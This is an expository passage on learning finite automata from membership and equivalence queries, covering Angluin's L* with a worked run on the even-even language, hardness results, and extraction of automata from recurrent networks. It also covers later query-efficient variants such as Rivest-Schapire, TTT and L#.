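# Learning automata from queries and extracting them from recurrent networks

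## Automata, queries and recurrent networks

Automata learning is the problem of reconstructing a finite-state machine from its inputs and outputs. Maler and Mens (2016), in *Learning Automata over Large Alphabets*, list Edward Moore's "Gedanken-experiments" of 1956 and a 1972 paper by E. Mark Gold among its early landmarks. Most later work builds on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* recovers any finite automaton exactly, in polynomial time, provided that something answers two kinds of question about the automaton.

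The system being queried can be a neural network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) used L* to extract finite automata from trained recurrent networks. Their paper, *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples*, is the long version of a 2018 conference paper. Later researchers replaced yes-or-no answers with probabilities and proved that an outsider can copy certain language models by querying them. All of this work relies on a small amount of classical theory.

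### Words, languages and finite automata

An alphabet is a finite set of letters. A word is a finite, possibly empty, sequence of letters, and ε denotes the empty word. A language is any set of words, finite or infinite.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine for deciding whether a word belongs to a language. It consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, one initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state δ(q, a) for each state q and letter a. The machine starts in the initial state and reads the word from left to right, applying δ at each letter. It accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the words in it.

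The even-even language consists of all words over the alphabet {a, b} with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, where zero counts as even. Its automaton has four states, which can be pictured as the corners of a square. Each a moves the machine along a horizontal side, each b moves it along a vertical side, and reading the same letter twice returns it to where it was. The top left corner is both the initial state and the only accepting one. In the table below, "odd, even" means an odd number of a's and an even number of b's so far.

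| State | Shortest prefix that leads there | Next state on a | Next state on b | Shortest suffix that leads to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | ε | odd, even | even, odd | ε |
| odd, even | a | even, even | odd, odd | a |
| even, odd | b | odd, odd | even, even | b |
| odd, odd | ab | even, odd | odd, even | ab |

On the word abba, the machine visits (odd, even), (odd, odd), (odd, even) and finally (even, even), so it accepts. On aba, it ends in (even, odd) and rejects.

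### Residuals

Once a machine has read a prefix u, all that matters about u is which suffixes v would complete it to a word of the language L. The set of these suffixes, {v : uv ∈ L}, is the residual of u.

Two prefixes with the same residual are interchangeable, since any continuation is accepted after both or after neither. They remain interchangeable when the same letter is appended to both. The residuals can therefore serve as the states of a machine. It starts in the residual of ε, moves from the residual of u to the residual of ua on reading a, and accepts in the states that contain ε.

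The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a language L is regular if and only if it has finitely many residuals. The construction just described proves one half. For the other half, suppose that two prefixes lead a DFA for L to the same state. The DFA then accepts the same suffixes after both, so the two prefixes have the same residual. Any DFA for L therefore needs at least one state per residual, so the machine constructed above is the smallest.

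The even-even language has exactly four residuals. It has at most four because the residual of a prefix depends only on whether its counts of a's and b's are odd or even. It has at least four because each suffix in the last column of the table completes prefixes with a different combination of parities. The suffix ab, for instance, completes exactly the prefixes with odd counts of both letters, and ε, a and b each pick out one of the other combinations. By contrast, the language of words made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's has infinitely many residuals, so it has no DFA. The suffix bbbbb completes the word after five a's but not after six, and any other two numbers of a's can be distinguished in the same way.

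In *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, Fisman calls this match between states and residuals the residuality property and notes that inference algorithms typically rely on it. The property helps an algorithm distinguish the states of a black box without observing them. Two prefixes lead to different states of the minimal DFA exactly when some suffix separates them, and the algorithm can look for such a suffix by testing words.

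### The two queries

In the setting Angluin introduced, the learner knows the alphabet and tries to identify an unknown regular language. It can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In this field, "teacher" means whatever supplies the answers, such as an idealised oracle, a program or a trained network.

In a membership query, the learner asks whether a chosen word is in the language. For the even-even language, the answer for abab is yes. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed automaton is right. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a word on which the proposal and the target disagree. Suppose the learner proposes a two-state automaton that tracks only the parity of the a's. The teacher could return b, which the proposal accepts and the target rejects.

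A teacher that can answer both membership and equivalence queries is called a minimally adequate teacher. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, later studied other kinds of query, such as whether a proposed set is a subset of the target or disjoint from it, but membership and equivalence remained the standard pair for automata. Neither is enough by itself for a fast algorithm. With both, L* fills in a table of answers until it has found a separate prefix for every residual. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that the number of queries L* makes is polynomial in the size of the alphabet, the number of states of the minimal DFA and the length of the longest counterexample.

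### Why choosing the questions helps

When the learner cannot choose which words to ask about, it may instead be given two finite lists, one of words in the language and one of words outside it. It is trivial to build a DFA that fits the lists, as a tree with one state for every prefix that occurs in them. This tree only memorises the data, so the interesting task is to find a small automaton. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, state this task as a yes-or-no problem: given the two lists and a number k, is there a DFA with at most k states that accepts every word on the first list and rejects every word on the second?

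This problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P = NP. The standard reference for this result is a 1978 paper by Gold, but the citation is slightly inaccurate because Gold's proof concerned Mealy machines, which attach outputs to transitions and can be more compact than DFAs. Lingg and colleagues found errors in two published adaptations of the proof to DFAs over a two-letter alphabet and supplied a correct proof.

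A 2020 reduction by Zhang from graph colouring shows why finding a small consistent DFA is hard. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) presents it in a slightly modified form. Graph colouring is the problem of giving each vertex of a graph one of K colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. In the reduction, every vertex and every edge becomes a letter. The empty word goes on the accept list, and every one-letter vertex word goes on the reject list. Each edge also gives two words, each consisting of one endpoint followed by the edge. One of these goes on the accept list and the other on the reject list. The edge letter is then a suffix that separates its two endpoints, so no consistent DFA can send both to the same state. Vertices without an edge between them may share a state. A consistent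 DFA with K + 1 states therefore exists exactly when K colours suffice, and deciding whether they do is NP-complete.

The lists give no label for a vertex followed by an edge that doesn't touch it, and these gaps make the problem hard. The known labels may fail to separate prefix u from v, and v from w, yet separate u from w, so the learner has to search through possible groupings. If a teacher filled every gap, identical answers would determine which prefixes belong together. Membership queries let the learner fill the gaps that matter.

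Pitt and Warmuth (1993) proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest possible. Dumitru and colleagues showed that finding the smallest consistent DFA stays NP-complete even when the sample consists of all the prefixes of a single binary string, each labelled as accepted or rejected. An engineer gets this kind of data from watching one long run of a machine that can't be reset.

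Polynomial-time algorithms find the smallest DFA when the sample is "characteristic" of the target, which roughly means that it contains the words needed to tell the states apart. Learning from given examples is hard because the sample is not guaranteed to be characteristic.

These hardness results all concern finding a small DFA. A weaker goal is to find any program that predicts the labels of new words. The usual framework for this goal is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys it. The learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution, each with its correct label. With high probability, it must produce a hypothesis that mislabels only a small fraction of further examples from the same distribution.

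Even this is apparently infeasible for DFAs. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant proved that a polynomial-time PAC learner for DFAs could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem, factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4), and recognise quadratic residues (squares modulo a composite). Their argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography anybody can encrypt, so the eavesdropper can encrypt messages of her choice and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. If she could learn that function from them, she could decrypt other people's messages. Yet the function is simple in the relevant sense, because the owner of the secret key can compute it quickly.

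Most of the technical work goes into making the decryption problem simple enough for very weak machines. Kearns and Valiant include the successive squares of the ciphertext in each example, so that little computation remains. In the end, DFAs that accept only words of one fixed length are enough. The result covers learners that do only slightly better than guessing, because earlier work on RSA had shown that predicting the last bit of a message slightly better than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message. It also covers every form of hypothesis that can be evaluated in polynomial time, such as neural networks.

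This result is conditional, and one could reasonably worry that it rests on a few problems from number theory. But Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, derived hardness from an unrelated assumption. They assumed that some function can stretch a short random string into a polynomially longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from random, even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Under that assumption, DFAs are hard to learn even when the examples are uniformly random bit strings of a given length and the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. Whether DFAs could be learned from uniform examples had been an open question since Leonard Pitt raised it in 1989.

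Membership queries account for essentially all of the gap. As Servedio explains, random examples can replace equivalence queries if one accepts a small error. A learner with random examples and membership queries can therefore learn DFAs in polynomial time, but if the cryptographic assumptions hold, a learner with random examples alone can't.

Membership queries do not always make learning efficient. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, shows under similar assumptions that no polynomial-time algorithm can predict intersections of several DFAs, even with membership queries. L* can still learn such an intersection, because it is a regular language, but the guarantee on its running time is relative to the size of the minimal DFA. That DFA can have as many states as the product of the sizes of the original DFAs, so the guarantee does not make learning efficient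 relative to their individual sizes.

### Recurrent networks as state machines

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of real numbers, the hidden state. It consists of an initial vector h₀ and a function g that takes the current hidden state h and a vector x for the next symbol and returns the new hidden state g(h, x). In the oldest design, the Elman network, g(h, x) = tanh(Wx + Uh + b), where training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b. Two later designs, the LSTM and the GRU, use more complicated formulas, which make them easier to train and better at handling long sequences. The differences don't matter much here, since all three designs compute the next state from the current state and a symbol.

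A DFA does the same. The vector h₀ corresponds to the initial state and g to the transition function δ. But the network's states are points in a space of perhaps hundreds of dimensions, and there is no finite list of them. A network trained on the even-even language may reach three different vectors after a, aaa and aaaaa, although a correct network must treat all three alike from then on. The residuals of such a network are still well defined, but there may be infinitely many of them, in which case no DFA matches the network exactly.

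The queries one can put to a network depend on how it maps its hidden state to an output. An RNN acceptor has a classifier that maps each hidden state to "accept" or "reject", so the network defines a language. An RNN language model maps each hidden state to a probability distribution over the next token, which may be a letter, a word or a piece of a word.

To answer a membership query with an acceptor network, one runs the network on the word and checks whether it accepts. The answer concerns the language that the network actually accepts, which may differ from the one its trainers intended. Equivalence queries are much harder because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, nobody can enumerate the network's states and compare them with a proposed automaton. A language model outputs probabilities, so one must either choose a rule that turns them into answers to membership queries or use a kind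 of automaton that computes numbers.

The hardness results for learning from examples are not an obstacle here, because anyone who has a trained network can run it on any word, including words absent from the training data.

People extract automata from networks to inspect, verify or copy the networks. A small automaton can show that a network with a perfect test score has learned the wrong rule, and engineers can check a finite automaton against a specification far more easily than a set of weights. Copying is the more adversarial use, since someone who can only send queries to a network may be able to build a working replica.

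## How the L* algorithm works

Angluin introduced L* in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It helps to start with an infinite table that has one row and one column for every word over the alphabet. The entry in row u and column v is 1 if the word uv is in the language and 0 if it isn't. The 1s in row u mark the suffixes that complete u, so each row represents a residual.

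Fisman uses this infinite table as a thought experiment. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, the table for a regular language has only finitely many different rows. Any two different rows differ in at least one column, so a finite set of columns can tell them all apart. A learner that already had the right prefixes and suffixes could fill in a small part of the table with membership queries and read the minimal DFA off it. L* starts with one row and one column and adds more until they are enough to determine the minimal DFA.

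### The observation table

The learner keeps a finite set S of prefixes and a finite set E of suffixes, both containing only ε at the start. The observation table has one column for each suffix in E. Its upper part has one row for each prefix in S, and its lower part has one row for each word outside S that extends a prefix in S by one letter. The learner fills each cell by asking a membership query about the row's word followed by the column's suffix.

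The upper rows are candidate states. The lower rows supply the transitions, because the row for sa shows which state the machine should enter when it reads the letter a after the prefix s. The table must be closed and consistent before the learner can build an automaton this way.

A table is closed if every lower row equals some upper row. If the row of sa equals no upper row, the automaton would have a transition to a state that doesn't exist yet. The learner fixes this by moving sa to the upper part and adding its one-letter extensions to the lower part.

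A table is consistent if, whenever two upper prefixes s and t have equal rows, sa and ta also have equal rows for every letter a. (In "consistent DFA", the word instead means that the automaton fits a list of labelled words.) If s and t have equal rows but sa and ta differ in the column of some suffix e, then exactly one of the words sae and tae is in the language, so s and t belong to different states. The learner adds ae to E, and the new column separates them.

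Once the table is closed and consistent, the learner builds a hypothesis from it:

- The states are the different upper rows.
- The initial state is the row of ε.
- A state is accepting if its row has a 1 in the column ε.
- On letter a, the machine moves from the row of s to the row of sa.

Björklund, Björklund and Martens check in *Learning Algorithms* that this definition makes sense. Several prefixes can share a row, but consistency guarantees that the next state is the same whichever of them one picks. Closedness guarantees that the next state is among the upper rows. Whether a state accepts is unambiguous because ε is always one of the columns.

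The whole algorithm is a loop:

1. Fill the empty cells of the table with membership queries.
2. If the table is not closed or not consistent, make one repair and go back to step 1.
3. Build the hypothesis and ask an equivalence query about it.
4. If the teacher answers yes, stop and output the hypothesis. Otherwise add the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, and go back to step 1.

### A run on the even-even language

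Yamamoto's *Learning Automata with Queries* works through the even-even language in full. Aparanji's *Angluin's Algorithm for Learning Regular Sets* uses the same target and the same two counterexamples. The learner begins by asking whether ε, a and b are in the language.

| Part | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 1 |
| lower | a | 0 |
| lower | b | 0 |

This table is not closed, because the row of a is 0 and the only upper row is 1. The learner moves a to the upper part and asks about aa and ab.

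| Part | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 1 |
| upper | a | 0 |
| lower | b | 0 |
| lower | aa | 1 |
| lower | ab | 0 |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because no two upper rows are equal. The first hypothesis has two states, an accepting one for the row 1 and a rejecting one for the row 0. Either letter leads from the accepting state to the rejecting one. From the rejecting state, a leads back to the accepting state and b stays in the rejecting state.

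The learner asks an equivalence query, and the teacher returns bb, which the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The learner adds b and bb to S. The column ε in the table below shows the entries at this point. The prefixes a and b both have the row 0, but aa is in the language and ba is not, so the table is inconsistent. Because aa and ba differ in the column ε, the learner adds the suffix a, which is a followed by ε.

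| Part | Prefix | ε | a (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 1 | 0 |
| upper | a | 0 | 1 |
| upper | b | 0 | 0 |
| upper | bb | 1 | 0 |
| lower | aa | 1 | 0 |
| lower | ab | 0 | 0 |
| lower | ba | 0 | 0 |
| lower | bba | 0 | 1 |
| lower | bbb | 0 | 0 |

With the new column, the table is closed and consistent. The upper part contains three different rows, so the second hypothesis has three states.

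| State | Upper prefixes with this row | Next state on a | Next state on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (initial, accepting) | ε, bb | 01 | 00 |
| 01 | a | 10 | 00 |
| 00 | b | 00 | 10 |

This automaton sends b and ab to the same state, although b has an even number of a's and ab has an odd number. The teacher returns abb as a counterexample. On abb, the hypothesis passes through states 01 and 00, ends in 10 and accepts, but the target rejects the string because it contains only one a.

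The first hypothesis had classified abb correctly. A new hypothesis in L* can be wrong about words that an earlier one got right. But each hypothesis has more states than the last, and the proof that the algorithm ends relies on that.

The learner adds ab and abb to S (a is already there). The first two columns of the next table show the result. The prefixes b and ab both have the row 00, but bb is in the language and abb is not. The learner therefore adds the suffix b.

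| Part | Prefix | ε | a | b (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| upper | a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| upper | b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| upper | bb | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| upper | ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| upper | abb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lower | aa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | ba | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | bba | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lower | bbb | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lower | aba | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lower | abba | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lower | abbb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

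The upper part now has four different rows. Row 100 means that both letter counts are even, 010 that only the count of a's is odd, 001 that only the count of b's is odd, and 000 that both are odd. Every lower row matches one of these four, and prefixes with equal rows have extensions with equal rows. The third hypothesis is the four-state automaton for the language, and the teacher answers yes.

The state for two odd counts has a row of all 0s. The shortest suffix that leads from this state to acceptance is ab. The learner never added ab as a column and didn't need to, since no other state fails all three of the tests ε, a and b.

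The run depends on which counterexamples the teacher chooses. Yamamoto also starts a variant in which the teacher refutes the first hypothesis with abab instead of bb. The learner then adds ab, aba and abab to S. The prefixes a and ab have equal rows, but aa is in the language and aba is not, so the learner adds the suffix a. After that, ab and aba still have equal rows, but abb is not in the language and abab is, so the learner adds the suffix b. The table now contains all four states, and the second hypothesis is already correct.

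In the even-even run, closedness fails only once, at the start. A consistency repair can also make it fail, as Björklund and colleagues show with the language of words over {a, b} whose second-to-last letter is b. The first table contains only zeros, so the first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample ba, and the learner adds b and ba to S. Now ε and b have equal rows, but appending a to each gives a, which is outside the language, and ba, which is in it, so the learner adds the column a. With two columns, the lower row of bb becomes 11, which matches no upper row. The learner moves bb up and gets the correct four-state automaton after a single counterexample.

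### Why the algorithm ends with the right automaton

Let n be the number of states of the minimal DFA for the target language. If two rows of the table differ in column v, then appending v to the two prefixes gives one word in the language and one outside it, so the prefixes have different residuals. The table therefore never contains more than n different rows.

Every repair in step 2 increases the number of different upper rows. When the learner restores closedness, it moves up a row that differs from every existing upper row. When it restores consistency, it splits a group of equal upper rows, and rows that were already different stay different. There can be at most n different upper rows, so the learner makes fewer than n repairs in the entire run, and step 2 always ends.

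We still need to bound the number of wrong hypotheses. The first step is to show that a hypothesis agrees with every entry of the table it came from. This isn't obvious, because the learner uses the column ε to choose the accepting states and the other columns only to tell states apart.

Let u be a prefix in the table and let v = aw be a suffix, where a is a letter and w is a shorter suffix. All proper prefixes of u are in S, so after reading u the hypothesis is in the state given by the row of u. Because the table is closed, some upper prefix s has the same row as u, and on reading a the hypothesis moves to the state given by the row of sa. The entry for sa and w equals the entry for s and aw, because both concern the word saw. The entry for s and aw equals the entry for u and aw, because s and u have equal rows. Moving the letter a from the suffix to the prefix therefore leaves the value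 in the table unchanged.

Repeating this step removes the whole suffix one letter at a time and ends in the column ε, which determines whether the hypothesis accepts. Each step requires the shorter suffix w to be in E, and it always is, because the learner forms each new suffix by adding one letter to the front of an existing one.

The hypothesis is also the smallest DFA that agrees with the table. In any DFA that agrees with the table, prefixes with different rows lead to different states, so the DFA needs at least one state per distinct row. If it has exactly one state per distinct row, the table determines all its transitions, so it is identical to the hypothesis except for the names of the states. Any DFA that agrees with the table but accepts a different language therefore has more states than the hypothesis, a result that Björklund and colleagues cite as the first theorem of Angluin's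 paper.

When the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it to S, so the table contains the correct answer for it along with all the old entries. The next hypothesis agrees with this larger table, so it agrees with the old table but differs from the old hypothesis on the counterexample. By the theorem, it must have more states, so each counterexample forces at least one new row.

The target's minimal DFA also agrees with every table, so by the same theorem a wrong hypothesis has fewer than n states. Each hypothesis has more states than the one before, so at most n − 1 can be wrong. L* therefore asks at most n equivalence queries, including the one answered yes. The even-even run took three equivalence queries rather than four because the learner had found the second state by closing the first table, before asking any.

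The bound holds for any choice of counterexamples. Angluin's definition of the query requires a successful method to work whichever counterexample it receives. The choice does affect the number of membership queries, because the learner adds every prefix of the counterexample to the table.

Because L* adds all the prefixes of each counterexample, it never receives the same one twice. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a variant that adds only one new prefix and one new suffix from each counterexample. In their worked example, the word bbb is a counterexample to two hypotheses in a row.

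### From Moore to Angluin

In his 1956 "Gedanken-experiments", Moore imagined an experimenter who feeds inputs to a machine and watches its outputs but can't look inside. Gaines recounts in *General System Identification* that Lotfi Zadeh proposed calling this problem "identification" in the same year, defining it as "determining the input-output relationships of a black box by experimental means". Zadeh listed "gedanken experiments" among the existing names for it.

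Moore found that no finite number of experiments can identify a black-box machine if nothing is known about its size. The same is true of learning a regular language from membership queries. After finitely many queries, there is always a word the learner has not asked about, and changing whether that word belongs to the language gives a different regular language that fits all the answers so far.

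Even if the learner knows the number of states, learning from membership queries alone can take exponentially long. For example, a DFA that accepts only one binary word of length m needs just m + 2 states, but the learner may have to query nearly all 2^m words of that length to find it. Angluin used this family of languages in *Queries and Concept Learning* to prove lower bounds. In her proof, an adversary answers no to each membership query, which eliminates only one candidate. Equivalence queries don't help either if the learner may propose only languages from the same family. L* has no such restriction, so it can propose an automaton that rejects every word. The only possible counterexample is then the accepted word itself.

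Gold's *System identification via state characterization* (1972), published in the control engineering journal *Automatica*, describes a hidden state by its responses to a set of tests. The rows in L* describe states in the same way.

Gold also had an algorithm, described by Björklund and colleagues, that builds an observation table from given examples. Its columns are all the suffixes of words in the sample. It starts with the prefix ε and adds a one-letter extension whenever the extension has a new row, much as L* does to close its table. If a cell concerns a word that the sample doesn't contain, the algorithm abandons the table and outputs a tree that only reproduces the sample. As more examples arrive, it eventually has all the words it needs, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

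Angluin's learner queries the missing entry instead of waiting for an example that supplies it. Yamamoto points out that a learner relying on a stream of examples has another weakness, because it may reach the correct automaton but cannot confirm that it is correct. The equivalence query provides that confirmation.

### What later methods keep

In the final table of the even-even run, the upper prefixes bb and abb are redundant because they have the same rows as ε and a, respectively. The four prefixes ε, a, b and ab are enough to represent the states. Maler and Mens picture such a set as a tree that reaches every state once. Three of the automaton's eight transitions form this tree, from ε to a, from ε to b and from a to ab. The rows of aa, ba, bb, aba and abb give the other five. A table with nine rows and three columns therefore determines the whole infinite table.

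Many later versions of L* store exactly one prefix per state. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) calls these prefixes "selectors" and the suffixes "test words". A table without duplicate upper rows is automatically consistent, so these versions only have to keep it closed. They must handle counterexamples differently, because duplicates come from adding all the prefixes of a counterexample.

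The same scheme also works when another relation between rows replaces equality. Fisman describes NL*, an algorithm by Bollig and colleagues that learns nondeterministic automata. Such an automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a word if at least one path ends in an accepting state. NL* needs no separate state for a row that is the entry-by-entry "or" of other rows. For the language of words whose second-to-last letter is b, the four rows are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The last is the "or" of 01 and 10, so three states are enough, while a DFA needs four.

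The entries can also be values other than yes or no. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) adapts L* to automata that assign a probability distribution to each state, and groups prefixes by an equivalence relation instead of requiring identical entries. Its termination proof has the same structure as the one for L*, with separate lemmas for tables that aren't closed, tables that aren't consistent, and counterexamples. For weighted automata, the relation between rows is linear dependence, so a row that is a weighted sum of other rows doesn't need its own state.

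## The cost of queries and substitutes for the equivalence query

Researchers usually measure the efficiency of automata learning by the number of queries rather than by computing time, because running the system tends to take longer than choosing the next query. Fujinami, Waga and colleagues (2025) note in *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* that a single letter of input can take milliseconds on an embedded system and seconds in a simulation that includes real hardware.

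Below, k is the number of letters, n is the number of states of the minimal DFA, and m is the length of the longest counterexample.

### Counting the queries L* makes

L* makes fewer than n repairs, and each repair adds at most one suffix, so the table never has more than n columns. Repairs also add fewer than n prefixes to the upper part. There are at most n − 1 counterexamples, and each adds up to m more prefixes. The upper part therefore has at most n + m(n − 1) rows, and the lower part has at most k times as many. Multiplying rows by columns gives at most n(k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) cells, which is of order kmn².

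In the even-even run, k was 2, n was 4 and m was 3, so the bound is 156 cells. The final table had 39. The learner queried only 27 different words because many cells share a word. For example, row ab with column a and row aba with column ε both correspond to aba.

The factor m is the weak point because the teacher may return a very long counterexample, and most of the rows it adds repeat states the learner has already found.

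### One useful suffix per counterexample

In 1993, Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire published a way to use binary search to find the useful part of a counterexample. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) explains the method for a learner that keeps exactly one upper prefix per state, the state's representative.

Let w be a counterexample of length m. For each i from 0 to m, take w and replace its first i letters with the representative of the state that the hypothesis reaches after reading them. At i = 0, this leaves w unchanged, so the target's answer is its verdict on w. At i = m, only the representative of the hypothesis's final state remains. The hypothesis accepts in that state exactly when the target accepts the representative, so the answer is the hypothesis's verdict on w. The two verdicts differ because w is a counterexample,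 so the answer must change somewhere between 0 and m. The learner finds such a place as follows:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to m.
2. Ask a membership query about the word for the midpoint.
3. Keep a half whose two ends have different answers.
4. Repeat until the ends are neighbours, i and i + 1.

This takes about log₂ m queries. Let s be the representative after i letters, a the next letter, t the representative after i + 1 letters, and v the rest of w. The hypothesis moves from s to t on a, so sa and t had equal rows, but exactly one of sav and tv is in the language. The learner adds v as a column, which separates sa from t. The row of sa now differs from every upper row, so the learner moves sa up and has a new state.

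Suppose the teacher refutes the first hypothesis of the even-even run with aabbaabb instead of bb. The two representatives are ε and a. The learner already knows the first two answers in the table below and asks for the other three in the order shown.

| i | Letters replaced | Representative | Resulting word | In the language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ε | aabbaabb | yes |
| 8 | aabbaabb | a | a | no |
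| 4 | aabb | a | aaabb | no |
| 2 | aa | ε | bbaabb | yes |
| 3 | aab | a | abaabb | no |

The answer changes between i = 2 and i = 3. The remaining letters, baabb, therefore separate the prefix b from the prefix a, and b becomes the third state. L* would have moved seven new prefixes into the upper part and added their extensions below.

With this method the table has at most n upper rows and kn + 1 rows in all, since every representative except ε extends another by one letter. It still has at most n columns, so filling it takes on the order of kn² queries. The binary searches, of which there are at most n − 1, add on the order of n log m. The total is therefore of order kn² + n log m, and the length of the counterexamples has little effect on it. For 10 letters, 100 states and counterexamples of length 1,000, the bound falls from about 109 million queries to about 101,000.

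The proof that an L* hypothesis agrees with its own table requires that removing the first letter of any suffix in the table gives another suffix in the table. Rivest and Schapire's learner adds baabb without adding aabb, so its next hypothesis can misclassify words in the table, including the old counterexample. The learner can then analyse the same word again, which takes new membership queries but no further equivalence query. The bound still holds because every analysis produces a new state.

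The same 1993 paper also addresses a practical difficulty with membership queries, which require resetting the machine to its initial state. Easwaran (2005), in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*, describes how Rivest and Schapire avoided resets by using a homing sequence, a fixed series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in. Every finite automaton has such a sequence, though the learner can't choose which state it leads to.

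### Trees instead of a table

A table has a cell for every combination of row and column, and many of these cells add no new information. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's 1994 textbook on learning theory replaced the table with a discrimination tree. Each inner node holds a suffix and each leaf holds a state. To find which state a prefix leads to, the learner starts at the root. At each inner node, it asks whether the prefix followed by the node's suffix is in the language and takes the "yes" or "no" branch, until it reaches a leaf.

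For the even-even language, the root of the tree can hold ε, with the initial state on its "yes" branch. The "no" branch leads to a node for the suffix a, and that node's "no" branch leads to a node for b. Placing the prefix aa takes one query, because the language contains aa, while placing ba takes three. The four representatives ε, a, b and ab leave five transitions to determine, which takes ten queries with the tree and fifteen with three full columns. The saving grows with the number of states if the tree is reasonably balanced, since a prefix then needs about log₂ n queries instead of up to n, but it is much smaller if the tree is badly unbalanced.

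TTT, which Isberner, Howar and Steffen published in 2014, also keeps the suffixes short. In the example above, the learner found that baabb separates a from b. The single letter b also separates them, since bb is in the language and ab is not. A learner that keeps baabb in its tree adds five letters to every later query at that node. TTT replaces such a suffix with a single letter followed by a suffix already in the tree. The main benefit is that queries contain fewer letters, which matters when counterexamples come from long random tests or recorded logs. The name TTT refers to the algorithm's three tree structures: one for the representatives, one for telling states apart, and one for storing the suffixes.

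L#, from 2022, stores the answers themselves in an observation tree, which has a node for every word the learner has asked about and for every prefix of such a word. Two nodes are "apart" if some suffix leads from them to different recorded answers. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) illustrates apartness with the even-even language. The eleven answers recorded in its tree are enough to show that ε, a, ab and aba lead to four different states. For instance, the suffix ab separates a from ab, because abab is in the language and aab is not. A table with the suffix ab would also need an answer for abaab, which the tree doesn't need.

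The learner keeps a set of nodes that are pairwise apart, called the basis, and looks at their one-letter successors. If a successor is apart from every basis node, it joins the basis as a new state. If it is apart from all but one, the learner takes it to be that state. If two or more candidates remain, the learner picks a suffix that separates two of them and tries it on the successor. This eliminates at least one of the two. L# looks only for differences between nodes, so it has no columns to fill, unlike L*, which looks for equal rows.

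*Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for L# as order kn² + n log m, the same as for Rivest and Schapire's method, but describes L# as faster than L* in practice and competitive with TTT.

### Why the learner needs both queries

The earlier example of a language with a single word works like a combination lock. If the secret is a binary word of length d, the learner may need 2^d − 1 membership queries, even if it knows d. For d = 40, the automaton has only 42 states, but the learner may need about a trillion queries, which would take 35 years at one query per millisecond.

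Easwaran attributes the difficulty to hard-to-reach states. Some automata have no such states. In a permutation automaton, each letter maps different states to different states, as both letters do in the even-even automaton. Rivest and Schapire have algorithms for this class that ask no equivalence queries. (By Moore's argument, such a learner must still know something about the size of the machine.)

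One equivalence query, proposing the automaton that rejects every string, reveals the lock's combination. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) used a separate argument to show that equivalence queries alone are too weak for DFAs in general, which settled an open question.

In her proof, the teacher picks the least informative counterexamples. Suppose that for every hypothesis of polynomial size, there is a short word on which almost all targets in a large family disagree with it. Returning this word rules out only the few targets that agree with the hypothesis on that word, so after polynomially many queries more than half of the family is still possible. Angluin proved that DFAs have families with this property. The locks are not such a family, because their majority vote, which accepts a word exactly when most of them do, is the automaton that rejects everything. In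 the families she used, each target has a small representation but the majority vote does not, so the learner can't propose it.

This result holds without assuming P ≠ NP or making any cryptographic assumption, but it requires that the teacher be free to choose which counterexample to return. Fisman mentions that if the teacher always returns the first counterexample in lexicographic order, a polynomial-time learner needs only equivalence queries.

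### Random words in place of a teacher

A bank card or a server can answer membership queries, since one can send it inputs and observe its behavior, but it can't answer equivalence queries, which test whether a proposed automaton is correct. Fisman cites applications where a model checker, which verifies properties of a known system, answers equivalence queries. With a black box, the learner has to use more membership queries instead.

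Angluin's 1987 paper already contained the simplest substitute. The learner draws random words from some distribution D, and compares the hypothesis with the target on each. If they disagree on a word, it is the counterexample. If they agree on all of them, the learner stops and outputs the hypothesis. For the i-th equivalence query, counting from 0, the number of words to draw is

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2),

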